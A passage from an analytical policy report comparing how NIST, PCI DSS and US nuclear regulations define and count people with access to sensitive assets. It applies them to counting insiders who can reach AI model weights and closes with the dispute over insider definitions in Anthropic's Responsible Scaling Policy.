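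If the company reports only current access, moving all 60 researchers from permanent to temporary permissions cuts its count by two-thirds, though the same people can still get to the weights by asking. If it reports only eligibility, the move does not alter the count, even though stolen logins have become less useful. With both numbers, a reader can see that the company has reduced its exposure on a given day but still trusts as many people as before.

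Both numbers could omit an administrator who can grant herself access without applying for it. She should be counted on a line for privileged users, like the one on the FISMA form. She may also be an approved researcher, so a company that wanted a single total would have to match names across the lists, as ODNI did with its databases, to avoid counting her twice.

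## PCI DSS: access defined by the data and the systems around it

The FISMA form counted the 40 researchers at Alder and Birch as ordinary users because its definition of privilege is about running systems. The payment card industry's rules start from the data instead, so they cover a clerk who can look up card numbers but can't change any settings. They also cover an administrator who runs the server that stores the card numbers but never looks at them.

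The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body whose members include the card brands, sets out the rules in its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The standard is meant for any organisation that handles card data or could affect the data's security, but the card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments decide who has to prove compliance. The 2024 edition, version 4.0.1, added no requirements, according to Bloomfield's *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council* (2025). But 51 requirements from version 4.0 became mandatory only after 31 March 2025, including the six-monthly review of user accounts. The council opened work on the next version in June 2026 with its *Request for Comments*.

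### Where the boundary runs

The standard protects the full card number, plus the cardholder's name, expiry date and service code if a company keeps them with it. It also protects security codes, PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe or chip. A company that stores, processes or transmits card numbers has a *cardholder data environment*. The standard applies to:

- systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit the data;
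- systems that don't handle the data but have unrestricted connections to systems that do;
- systems, people and processes that could affect the data's security.

The first two groups make up the cardholder data environment, and the last extends the standard's scope well beyond it. The council's examples include login servers, badge readers, security cameras and the tools that deploy code to the environment. Alder could omit the 12 engineers who deploy code from its NIST list by calling their work ordinary engineering. An equivalent of the PCI scope would include them, because the code they deploy could affect the security of the weights.

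Encrypting card data doesn't generally take it out of scope. A storage firm that holds only encrypted card data and can't decrypt it may be able to exclude the data from its own assessment, but whoever can decrypt the data generally remains responsible for it.

Each company must document its scope and confirm it at least once a year and after any significant change. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must do this every six months. Under Requirement 12.5.2, the company must at least trace how card data moves and find every place that holds it, including backups and any locations outside the currently defined environment. It must also identify connected systems and outside firms with access, and justify anything it excludes. An assessor then checks the scope separately.

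This work is necessary because companies often don't know where their data is. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016) reported that investigators kept finding breached companies that hadn't known there was card data on the compromised systems. A list of people with access to known locations would have missed anyone who could reach the forgotten ones. The current standard suggests using software to search for stray card numbers, including in error logs. AI developers have the same problem with untracked copies of weights, and NIST's rules on privileged accounts do little to help developers find them.

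### What the glossary leaves open

The council's definition of a *privileged user* is weaker than its definition of scope. The glossary defines the term as "any user account with greater than basic access privileges", so it refers to an account rather than a person. The glossary doesn't define "basic", and adds that these accounts' privileges can vary greatly depending on the organisation, the job and the technology.

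Alder could decide that reading weights is a basic privilege for a researcher, since all its researchers have it. The standard's vocabulary gives this some support. It uses *access* for the ability to reach a system or data, and *privileges* for what a user may do there, such as read, change or delete. Somebody who can read every card number but change none might have a lot of access and fairly basic privileges. If the two companies reported only privileged users under this definition, Alder could still report 13 and Birch 65.

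This is less of a problem than it would be under NIST, because the main PCI rules on reviewing access cover every user account in scope, privileged or not.

### The requirements that produce lists

Requirement 7 restricts access to what each job needs. Under 7.2.1, a company works out which jobs need which systems and data, and under 7.2.2 it gives each user the least privilege their job requires. Under 7.2.3, an authorised person must approve those privileges, and the company must record the approval.

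Under Requirement 7.2.4, the company must review all user accounts and their privileges, including those of vendors and other third parties, at least once every six months (the EU's code of practice for AI has a similar check). The company must correct any access that no longer suits the person's job, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is still appropriate. Under SP 800-53, Alder chose to review three kinds of administrator once a year. It couldn't do that under PCI DSS because the council has fixed both the interval and the accounts to review.

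The assessor tests 7.2.4 in two steps:

1. She examines the company's policies and procedures to verify that they provide for a review with all of those features.
2. She interviews the people responsible and examines the documented results of past reviews.

At Alder, she might ask for the January and July reviews and look for the contractors' accounts in both. A missing July review would be a fault, and so would a review that covered only employees. Neither step requires her to count the people who have access. The test for 7.2.3 examines the systems more directly, because she has to compare user IDs and their privileges with the recorded approvals, which could expose a researcher whose access nobody approved.

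PCI DSS has separate rules for *application and system accounts*, which are much like the non-user accounts on the FISMA forms. Requirement 7.2.5 limits these accounts to the access that the software needs, and 7.2.5.1 requires the company to review them at an interval that it chooses and supports with a risk analysis. An AI developer's coding agents would probably fall into this category and so be counted separately from its employees.

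#### From accounts to people

Requirement 8 makes it easier to count people from a list of accounts, because every user must have a unique ID before getting access. A company may use shared logins only in exceptional circumstances, with management's approval and a way to trace each action to an individual. The company still has to match IDs to names before it can count people.

The rules also limit how long old accounts stay on the list. A company must revoke access immediately when somebody leaves, and it must remove or disable an account within 90 days of its last use. A researcher who moves to other work could therefore stay in the count for up to three months if nobody notices the move. Vendors' remote-support accounts must be off except when needed, so a snapshot of active accounts might omit a vendor's engineer who has access several times a month, although the six-monthly review would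 include her.

#### Direct queries

Under Requirement 7.2.6, most users must reach stored card data through an application or some other controlled method that limits what each role can do. Only the responsible administrators may query the database directly. A call-centre worker might type in a customer's name and see one record, while a database administrator could retrieve every record at once. The council explains that misuse of query access has regularly caused data breaches.

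The assessor again starts by examining policies and procedures and interviewing staff to verify that the company has a process for granting this access as the rule requires. She then examines the configuration settings for querying the stored data. The settings are better evidence of who has access than the policy. If the policy allows four administrators to query the database but the settings allow eleven people, the company has granted access to seven more people than it intended.

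#### Key custodians

The strictest limits on numbers apply to people who handle the keys that decrypt card data. Requirement 3 restricts access to unencrypted parts of a key to "the fewest number of custodians necessary", and the assessor examines access lists to check this. Each custodian must formally accept the role, which leaves a record of names. But the council sets no maximum and says only that the number should ideally be very small. An assessor would find it hard to prove that nine custodians are too many if the company insists it needs nine. RAND's cap of 20 people who may copy weights is cruder but much easier to check.

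When staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, no one person is allowed to know the whole key or complete an operation alone. The council gives the example of a key in three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. A custodian who once held part A should never receive part B, because she would then know enough to rebuild the key. A list of current custodians wouldn't reveal this problem, so the company has to track past ones too.

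Past access matters even more for model weights than for encryption keys. When a key custodian leaves, a company can replace the key and encrypt the data again, but revoking a researcher's access doesn't disable a copy of the model they have already taken. This is a reason to publish both the number of people who have access today and the number who have had it at any time during the year.

### Model weights in place of card numbers

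| PCI DSS | Equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|
| Full card number | A usable copy of the weights, including backups |
| Cardholder data environment | Systems that store, train or run the model, and systems with unrestricted connections to them |
| Systems that could affect the data's security | Login servers, key management, monitoring and code-deployment tools |
| Direct query of stored data | Opening or copying the weight files |
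| Access through an application | Running code on the weights through an interface that limits what comes out |

With these equivalents, all 65 people in the earlier table would be in scope at both Alder and Birch. The 40 researchers are in scope because they read the weights, and the other 25 because they run or change systems that could expose the weights. The two companies have identical staff and systems, so a good definition should give both the same total. The scope might also include people the table leaves out, such as whoever runs the badge readers.

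A single total of 65 would still combine people who can read the weights with people who run the login server, although their access is different. The rule on direct queries suggests reporting separate counts for people who can open the files, people who can use the weights only through an interface, and people who run the surrounding systems. These groups are fairly close to RAND's categories, except that a direct query can mean either reading or copying, which RAND caps separately.

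Requirement 7.2.6, copied word for word, would also be stricter than RAND. It would stop all 40 researchers from opening the weight files, because they aren't administrators. Alder could try renaming them "research administrators", but the council says the exception is for people who need direct access for administrative duties. A regulator that only wanted a count could keep the distinction and drop the ban.

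#### Where the comparison is harder

Model weights are harder to define than card data. A card number is short and has a standard format, so it is usually clear whether a file contains one. A model may be spread over many files, and training leaves behind earlier versions, some almost as good as the finished one. A definition would have to specify whether someone who can open half the files has access, and whether earlier versions count. I expect any sensible rule to include nearly finished versions, but the phrase "the model's weights" doesn't make that clear.

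Weights are also harder than card data to keep in a few places. The council advises card companies to reduce the number of locations that hold card data, but an AI developer with millions of customers has to load the weights onto every server that answers their requests. Its equivalent of the cardholder data environment could therefore include much of its computing infrastructure. Some of those servers may belong to a cloud company. PCI DSS requires a company to identify outside firms with access and monitor their compliance, but the cloud company's administrators may appear only on the cloud company's lists, so a developer that counted only the accounts it manages would miss them.

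PCI DSS usefully excludes trivial access. Its access rules don't apply to cardholders using their own cards, and several of its rules on IDs exempt shop-till accounts that can reach only one card number at a time, for a single sale. A count of people with access to model weights could similarly exclude the public and any employee who only types questions into the finished chatbot. Interfaces for researchers would need a firmer limit, perhaps based on how much data a user can take out, as in RAND's example of one gigabyte a month.

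### Narrowing the scope by redesigning the network

A company can shrink its PCI scope through *segmentation*, which means isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network. The council doesn't require segmentation, but without it the entire network is in scope.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees on one undivided network, and 65 of them work with the weights or the systems around the weights. All 2,000 have accounts on systems in scope, so a count based on scope alone would be 2,000. If the developer isolates the weight servers and their supporting systems, the count might fall to 65, even though everyone's job stays the same.

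The lower number can reflect a real improvement in security. A system is out of scope only if an attacker who took it over still couldn't affect the security of the data. If the new barriers pass that test, an intruder who steals a salesperson's login is less able to reach the weights than before. The assessor must verify that the segmentation is good enough. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance* describes penetration testing as a critical tool for checking it.

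People can disagree in good faith about whether a barrier is good enough. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that this depends heavily on how a company has set up its network, and its *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) acknowledges that many organisations struggle to work out which systems need protection. Suppose another 30 engineers at both Alder and Birch maintain a library of shared software that the weight servers download. Alder leaves them out because its servers inspect each download, so it reports 65 people. Birch reports 95 because it includes them, on the grounds that the inspection might miss something.

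This resembles the dispute over NIST's blanks, but an assessor has more power to settle it. Under SP 800-53, she had to judge Alder against its own definition, whereas PCI DSS requires Alder to justify the exclusion and lets her reject it if a compromised library could expose the data. Reporting the lines separately would also keep the argument about the library from affecting the count of people who can open the files.

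### Samples and custom controls

PCI assessors may test a sample of accounts instead of checking every one, provided that they choose it independently from the complete population, make it representative, explain its size and pick a different one for each assessment. The company must still apply the requirements to everything in scope.

Sampling works reasonably well for judging whether a process is sound, but it can easily miss a few errors in a count. If 6 of a company's 300 accounts should have been removed and the assessor checks 25 at random, she has about a 59% chance of finding none of the six. A sample drawn from the company's own list can't include anyone missing from that list, so to find omissions she would have to start with the accounts on the systems and check them against the list.

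For most counts of who can access model weights, it is better to check everyone than to sample. The council encourages assessors to test everything when automated tools make that quick, and comparing 65 people or even a few hundred with a company's login records shouldn't take long.

PCI DSS also offers a *customised approach*, which lets a company meet the stated objective of most requirements in its own way instead of following the requirement as written. The company must analyse the risk, test its control and give the evidence to the assessor, who then designs her own tests. An assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, describes this option as suitable for organisations with mature risk management.

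The effect of this on a count depends on the requirement. The objective for 7.2.4 is that management periodically verifies that privileges are correct, and it does not specify six months. A company might replace its twice-yearly review with software that checks every account against staff records each night, which would probably make its count more accurate. It might also propose a yearly review, but the council expects a custom control to be at least as secure as the original, and the assessor could refuse. The objective for 7.2.6 allows much less variation, because it still prohibits direct queries by anyone except an authorised administrator.

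A company can use different methods for the same requirement on different systems. Two AI developers with this freedom might publish figures that were equally correct but checked in different ways and at different times. For certain organisations that must undergo extra validation, the council removes this freedom by repeating the six-month review in an appendix and ruling out the customised approach. A common count for weights could likewise require a single definition and reporting date, while leaving companies free to choose their own security tools.

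### Reviewed lists without a published total

None of these requirements makes a company publish how many people have access. Detailed assessment results go into a Report on Compliance, which the company may treat as sensitive, and the assessor's firm must keep what it learns confidential. A shorter document, the Attestation of Compliance, isn't considered sensitive, and service providers are expected to share it with their customers. A customer can therefore learn that a payment processor passed its assessment without learning how many people can reach the card data.

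There are good reasons to protect the full report, which may describe the network and its defences in detail, but a total tells an attacker very little about how to get in. An AI developer could publish the number on each line, with the date and a short description of the scope, and keep the names and network diagrams private. Most of the work of counting would already be done, since management has to approve a list of accounts every six months. The assessor would need an additional test, however, because the existing one for 7.2.4 checks that the company reviewed its accounts properly but doesn't include confirming how many people hold them.

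## Nuclear material: access defined by what a jobholder could do

An executive with no login on the weight servers would probably be missing from a NIST list of privileged accounts and from a PCI review, because both are based on accounts. But she might be able to order an engineer to copy the weights. US rules on nuclear material would include her equivalent at a fuel plant, because they define access by what the person in each job could do.

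The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States. Its rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 73 covers guarding sites and material, and Part 11 covers who may hold a job that gives access to the most dangerous material. That material belongs to a group called *special nuclear material* (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium).

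### Categories of material and authorisations for people

The NRC sorts special nuclear material into Categories I, II and III by type and quantity, and Category I needs the most protection. People who work near the material need one of two authorisations, NRC-U or NRC-R, depending on their jobs. "Category I access" therefore means access to Category I material and doesn't specify which authorisation somebody holds.

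A third scheme uses almost the same names. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (2026) concerns "category 1" and "category 2" quantities of 16 radioactive materials, which Part 37 covers. The rules on NRC-U and NRC-R do not use those categories.

*§ 73.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the thresholds for Categories I to III. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The thresholds for enriched uranium are in grams of the uranium-235 it contains, and those for plutonium and uranium-233 are in grams of the material itself.

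| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5,000 or more | Over 1,000, under 5,000 | Over 15, up to 1,000 |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2,000 or more | Over 500, under 2,000 | Over 15, up to 500 |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | Never | 10,000 or more | Over 1,000, under 10,000 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10,000 or more |

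Many sites hold a mixture, so the NRC uses a formula to decide whether the total reaches Category I:

formula grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. A total of 5,000 or more is a *formula quantity*, also called Category I.

Suppose a plant has 2,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,300 grams of plutonium. The formula gives 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,300 = 5,250, so the plant has a formula quantity even though the materials weigh only 3,300 grams together. With 101 grams less plutonium, the total would be 4,997.5 and the material would fall into Category II. The NRC's rule on listing jobs applies only to formula quantities, so a plant that never held more than the smaller amount wouldn't have to submit a list.

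The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the licensee (the company that holds the NRC licence) doesn't choose it, so two plants with the same material are classified the same way. A company also can't necessarily avoid the threshold by dividing its material between neighbouring buildings, because the NRC treats sites that are close enough together as one when it considers how to protect them. A rule for model weights would need a similar provision for a developer that splits a model's files across several servers, each holding too little to be useful alone.

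### How a plant lists its jobs

The list comes from eCFR's *§ 11.11 General requirements*, which covers licensees that use, process, store or ship formula quantities. Exceptions include non-power reactors (such as research reactors) and some sites that hold only irradiated material.

The licensee first has to identify and describe every job whose holder could steal or divert the material, or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation. Diverting means moving material from its authorised use. The holder of the job might be able to do this in any of three ways:

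1. by working alone;
2. by cooperating with somebody who doesn't have NRC-U, the higher authorisation;
3. by directing or coercing anybody else into helping.

The executive in the opening example qualifies under the third of these because she can give orders to someone who knows how to open the vault, even if she doesn't know how herself.

The licensee can't leave everything to its own judgement, because some jobs are always on the list:

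- every position in the security force;
- managers who can direct the security force or change security procedures;
- managers who can direct routine movements of the material, or the routine status of equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation;
- jobs that require unescorted access inside the site's alarm stations;
- jobs that require unescorted access to the material, or to areas containing that vital equipment.

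A gate guard and the person who watches the alarms may never see any plutonium, but nuclear security rules count both as having access because either could help a thief by doing nothing. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably the employee who watches for unusual downloads and decides which warnings to investigate. A list of people with permission to open the weights wouldn't include that employee.

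The licensee then makes a second list, of jobs that aren't on the first list but require unescorted access to the *protected area*, which is surrounded by physical barriers and which people can enter only with the licensee's permission. This list might include the job of an office worker whose desk is inside the barriers but who never goes near the material.

People with an escort can enter without either authorisation. That makes sense for a visiting electrician, but a company could use escorts to shorten its list of authorised people without changing who goes in. The same could happen with model weights if a developer stopped counting researchers who work while a colleague watches on a video call. How well this protected the weights would depend on whether the colleague understood what was on the screen.

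People with unescorted access can still be watched. According to a footnote in NRC's *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access*, the job rule leaves in place a separate requirement for ways to observe people in *material access areas*, the vaults and buildings that hold the material.

#### Why the rule mentions the other person's authorisation

The second way of stealing includes only cooperation with people who lack NRC-U. Without that limit, a cleaner's job might require NRC-U because a vault manager could hand him a package to carry out. The vault manager already needs NRC-U because he could steal the material alone, so the cleaner may not need it if he has no other useful partner. If two people without NRC-U could steal the material together, at least one of their jobs should have been on the list.

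This works for deciding whom to investigate, but it is an awkward way to count people. Alder and Birch each have 12 engineers who deploy code and two encryption key managers. Suppose any engineer could take an encrypted copy of the weights and either key manager could decrypt it, but nobody could do both. Suppose also that the engineers and key managers can't give each other orders.

Alder gives the higher authorisation to its two key managers. Every possible partner for its engineers then has that authorisation, so the engineers' jobs don't meet the test. Birch authorises its 12 engineers instead, so its key managers' jobs don't meet the test for the same reason. Both companies have followed the general wording correctly, but Alder reports 2 people and Birch reports 12.

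The NRC has less trouble with this because the jobs that are always on the list settle many cases and the Commission makes the final decision. A rule for model weights could avoid the problem by counting anyone who could steal the weights alone, plus any two people who could steal them only by working together. At either company, that rule would count 14 people from these two groups. It would still leave out the cleaner, because the vault manager doesn't need his help.

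### What NRC-U and NRC-R involve

The jobs on the first list require NRC-U, and those on the second require at least NRC-R. eCFR's *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access* (Part 11) defines each as a decision that a person is eligible for that kind of job. NRC-U requires a Tier 5 background investigation, comparable to the one for a Top Secret clearance. NRC-R requires a less demanding Tier 3 investigation, and people with a suitable Secret clearance can get the same access when they visit on official business.

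The licensee files the application for the employee. It normally includes a long personal questionnaire, two sets of fingerprints, and a statement of the job the person will do and the authorisation it needs. The statement must refer to the licensee's security plan so the NRC can check the request against the list of jobs. After the investigation, the NRC makes what the rule calls a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment" about whether to trust the person. Somebody whose record raises doubts can have the case reviewed.

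NRC-U normally lasts five years and NRC-R ten. To renew either one, the licensee has to state again that the person's job requires it. These renewals are less frequent than the PCI standard's six-monthly reviews, but the NRC also has the person investigated again.

A licensee has a reason to keep its list short because each authorisation costs money. The NRC charges the cost of the investigation plus 90.2% for processing, so the fee for an investigation billed at $1,000 would be $1,902.

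Drivers, pilots and escorts who move the material also need NRC-U. So do the people who arrange a shipment or can change its route or schedule, even if they work hundreds of miles away. Before each shipment, the licensee must confirm and record the name and authorisation number of everybody assigned to it, and keep that record for three years after the last shipment. AI developers also move weights between data centres. Because an engineer who can redirect a transfer never opens a file, she may be easy to overlook.

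The number of people with NRC-U won't exactly match the number who can get to the material. A visitor on official business with a suitable Top Secret clearance may have the same unescorted access without holding NRC-U. An employee with a lower clearance may start work in an NRC-U job while the NRC processes a complete application. Some people may still hold NRC-U after moving to a job that doesn't need it, if nobody has cancelled it. To count people with access to model weights, it would be better to count those who currently do the listed jobs, including temporary staff and visitors, than to count certificates.

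### Who decides which jobs qualify

The licensee proposes the list of jobs as part of its security plan, and the NRC approves the plan. The rule applies to any job the NRC decides meets the test, whether or not the licensee agrees. Existing plants had to submit their lists by 26 December 1985. Starting one year after approval, nobody could work in an NRC-U job without the authorisation, with a few exceptions.

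This is the biggest difference from SP 800-53, under which Alder could leave its engineers off the list. PCI assessors can also overrule a company, but they work for many firms and two of them might disagree about the same network, whereas a single agency reads every nuclear licensee's list.

The NRC can also seek a court order or a civil penalty to enforce its decisions, and wilful violations of most of Part 11 are crimes. The NRC can grant exemptions if they are lawful and don't create an undue risk, so plants may not all follow identical rules.

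Part 73 gives inspectors a second record they could use. According to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), certain licensees must keep the name, address and badge number of every person authorised to have access to special nuclear material or vital equipment, along with the areas each may enter. This record shows authorised access, while the Part 11 list of jobs is closer to showing effective access. Comparing the two might reveal a manager who has no badge for the vault but could order someone else to remove material from it.

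### The Energy Department and the IAEA

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, runs its own scheme, the Human Reliability Program (HRP), under Part 712. According to its *What Is the HRP?*, people need certification if their position gives them access to Category I material or makes them responsible for transporting or protecting it. The programme also covers work on nuclear explosives.

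The definition of access again depends partly on opportunity. In an older text of *Establishment of and Procedures for the Human Reliability Program*, it includes being close enough to Category I material to have a chance to divert or steal it. The department gives more weight to people's state of mind and health than the NRC does in its job rule. eCFR's *Establishment of and Procedures for the Human Reliability Program* aims to ensure that people in these positions meet the highest standards of reliability and of physical and mental suitability, and the department evaluates them continuously.

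Managers must also try to keep positions out of the programme. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Designation of HRP positions* requires a manager to analyse the risks of a position before nominating it. If tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, the department must introduce them where practicable. For example, a technician who works alone with the material might not need certification if the department could redesign her work so that she never handled it.

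AI developers could usefully do the same by asking, before adding a job to the count, whether it needs that much access. If they removed access that jobs didn't need, the count would fall because fewer people could steal the weights, and readers would have some reason to treat a lower number as an improvement. As with PCI segmentation, an outsider would still need to check that the new limits worked.

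The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance for governments on insiders, who it says have three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. The NRC's list of jobs covers access and authority fairly well, since it includes people who can enter the vault and managers who can give orders. Knowledge is harder to list, because an engineer who designed a developer's backup system may know where old copies of the weights are long after she has moved to another team. The IAEA leaves each country to write its own rules, so its guidance doesn't provide a common definition that would make counts comparable.

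### Published totals and the 2026 revisions

Part 11 doesn't require the NRC or its licensees to publish how many people hold NRC-U or NRC-R, whereas ODNI has to report its totals of clearance holders to Congress. The NRC could presumably produce a total easily, because it decides every application. The job lists are unlikely to be public, because the NRC restricts *Safeguards Information*, which includes detailed security plans for protecting nuclear material, where its release could make theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

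That secrecy is sensible, because a list of every job that would let someone steal plutonium would help a criminal decide whom to bribe. But as with PCI reports, the totals needn't be secret.

The NRC has been rewriting many of its rules under an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. Part 11 has changed very little so far. A March 2026 amendment added Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors, to the regulations whose definitions Part 11 uses. The test for jobs still had its 1985 wording in July 2026.

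The NRC's June 2026 proposal on security would change much more, but it lists Parts 26, 72, 73 and 95 as the main regulations involved, not Part 11. It proposes no new or revised definition of *formula quantity*. For plants with Category I material, it would reduce the number of security exercises and revise the fitness tests for guards. It would also let licensees replace numbered badges with another way of identifying people, as long as they kept records of everyone enrolled.

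For much of the rest of Part 73, the NRC proposes to replace detailed instructions with objectives that licensees can meet in their own way. Power reactor licensees, for example, could determine their own minimum number of armed responders instead of needing at least ten, and would audit their staff authorisation programmes every 36 months instead of every 24. As with FedRAMP's similar move, giving companies more freedom over how they protect something is not a reason to let them decide whom to count.

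In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final security rule for 23 November 2026. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order.

Another proposal, on very small reactors, might affect the rules on access. A schedule from the HPS, a society of radiation safety specialists, lists Parts 11 and 73 among the regulations the proposal involves (HPS, 2026). That could mean another cross-reference, like the one in March, or a more substantial change. NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a proposal on licences for nuclear materials, includes neither part.

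### Missing plutonium and copied weights

Stealing plutonium leaves a plant with less of it, so a careful enough measurement should reveal the loss. The NRC relies on this. Its reporting and record-keeping rules apply to licensees with as little as one gram of the relevant material, according to eCFR's *§ 74.2 Scope*. Many sites with formula quantities must also have an NRC-approved accounting system and promptly investigate anomalies, according to *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*.

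These measurements also help test the list of jobs. If material is missing and nobody on the list could have taken it, the licensee has probably overlooked a job or a way out of the building. The check is imperfect, because measurements have errors and a patient thief might take amounts too small to stand out. But it can reveal a gap in the list even if the licensee didn't think of the right people in advance.

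An AI developer has no such check. Copying the weights leaves the original files unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal a theft. The developer has to rely on access logs and on monitoring what leaves its network, and a thief may have found a route that neither covers. If the developer has left somebody off its list, it might not find out until the stolen model appears elsewhere, if ever.

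Quantity is also harder to interpret for model weights. The NRC's formula counts a gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, which lets the agency add different materials together. There is no accepted formula for adding half of this year's best model to a complete copy of last year's. A regulator could avoid the problem by naming the models that count and treating any usable copy as over the threshold, but it would have to define "usable" and revise its list often.

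The other large difference is that the few companies with enough nuclear material to need a job list all answer to the NRC, while AI developers have no equivalent agency that approves a list of jobs from which somebody could steal their weights. Without one, developers may be able to interpret "could steal" as freely as they fill in the blanks in SP 800-53.

Alder and Birch each have 40 researchers who can read the weight files, and both companies use the same monitoring software. Under the general wording alone, Alder might count none of these researchers, arguing that they couldn't steal the weights because the software would notice a large download. Birch might count all 40, arguing that they could take the weights a little at a time. It is hard to prove either company wrong without a test.

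The NRC largely prevents this argument by naming specific jobs. Anyone whose job requires unescorted access to the material is on the list, however good the alarms are. An equivalent rule for AI would count every researcher who can open the files without supervision, so both companies would report 40. Named jobs are probably more useful than the general test of ability for comparing companies, but the general test is still needed to cover jobs that nobody thought to name.

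### Whether the test needs a physical object

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the ability-based definition. Because plutonium is conserved, a plant can discover a theft more easily, but this doesn't help much in deciding who could commit one. It makes sense to ask whether the person in a job could steal the material alone, with one helper, or by giving an order, and the same question applies to model weights.

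Working out beforehand who could take a copy may matter more for weights than the same exercise does for nuclear material. A plant that overlooks a job that would let someone steal material might still notice the loss and recover it, but a developer that makes the same mistake may never learn that its weights were copied.

This reply seems right about the material, and the NRC's approach helps decide where a count of effective access should stop. The NRC asks what a *job* would let its holder do, so an accountant doesn't qualify merely because he is a skilled hacker. It also limits the kinds of help that count. These limits leave out some real threats, but they produce a list that a company could finish.

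The reply is a weaker answer to the objection about the regulator. An industry body could publish a list of jobs that always count, and independent assessors could check each company's additions, but a developer that disliked the result might choose another assessor. The proposed SL5 Standard, which has its own tiers for positions, would face the same problem if nobody had the power to overrule a company.

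An AI developer would also have to update its list much more often than a fuel plant, because an engineer can take just an afternoon to change who can reach a weight server, whereas moving a vault is a large project that a regulator can review in advance. A job list approved in January might be wrong by March even if the company hired nobody and changed no job titles. Developers would therefore have to repeat the test after each significant change to the systems around the weights, and date each count so that readers knew which version of those systems it described.

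## Access wording in developers' frameworks and the EU code of practice

AI developers have written some of their own rules about who can access model weights. Anthropic defined a class of insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". One of its employees later wrote that he had taken this to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The two readings could differ by thousands of people, because Anthropic also offers Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

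### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The version in dispute, 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. Under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

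Version 2.2 made an exception for two kinds of insider, those compromised by a state and those it called sophisticated. Before that, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its history of the policy, the exception covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version distinguished two kinds of risk:

- *Basic insider risk* comes from insiders with no access, whether persistent or temporary, to the systems that process the weights.
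- *Sophisticated insider risk* comes from insiders who have persistent access to those systems or can ask for temporary access.

A researcher who has no access but can request it fits both of these definitions, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had promised to guard against her. ODNI avoids this problem when it counts security clearances by separating people who are eligible for access from people who have it.

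Most of the argument was about people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted the objection there in November 2025 under the title *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
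2. Those companies offer Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The second step of the argument is an inference from where Claude is sold, and the fourth depends on security arrangements that outsiders can't inspect.

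Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a brief message that the May 2025 exception for sophisticated insiders answered the objection. Both replies can be true, since the ASL-3 protections weren't required to stop a sophisticated insider.

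Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden (presumably Holden Karnofsky), also thought the exception covered this case. He cited CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whose definition of insider threats seemed to him to support a broad reading of "insider". He doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners.

Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic would call a Google executive an Anthropic insider. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under the broad reading, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Both figures are guesses, but they differ by a factor of at least 20. The policy's change log gives his reading some support, because Anthropic justifies the exception there by the small number of *employees* who might be capable of theft and doesn't mention anyone at a partner company.

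Holden replied that most people covered by the definition would be inside Anthropic, because he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the definition referred to access to *systems*, which data-centre executives surely had. Holden then wrote that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that he had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

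This admission shifted the argument to whether Anthropic was protected against people such as a cloud company's technician who can log in to a machine that runs Claude but has no permission to open the weights. If cloud staff count as insiders, the written definition makes him a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic doesn't have to stop him. Under Holden's reading he isn't a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic does have to stop him. Holden accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, although he didn't know all the details and the judgement wasn't his to make. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected.

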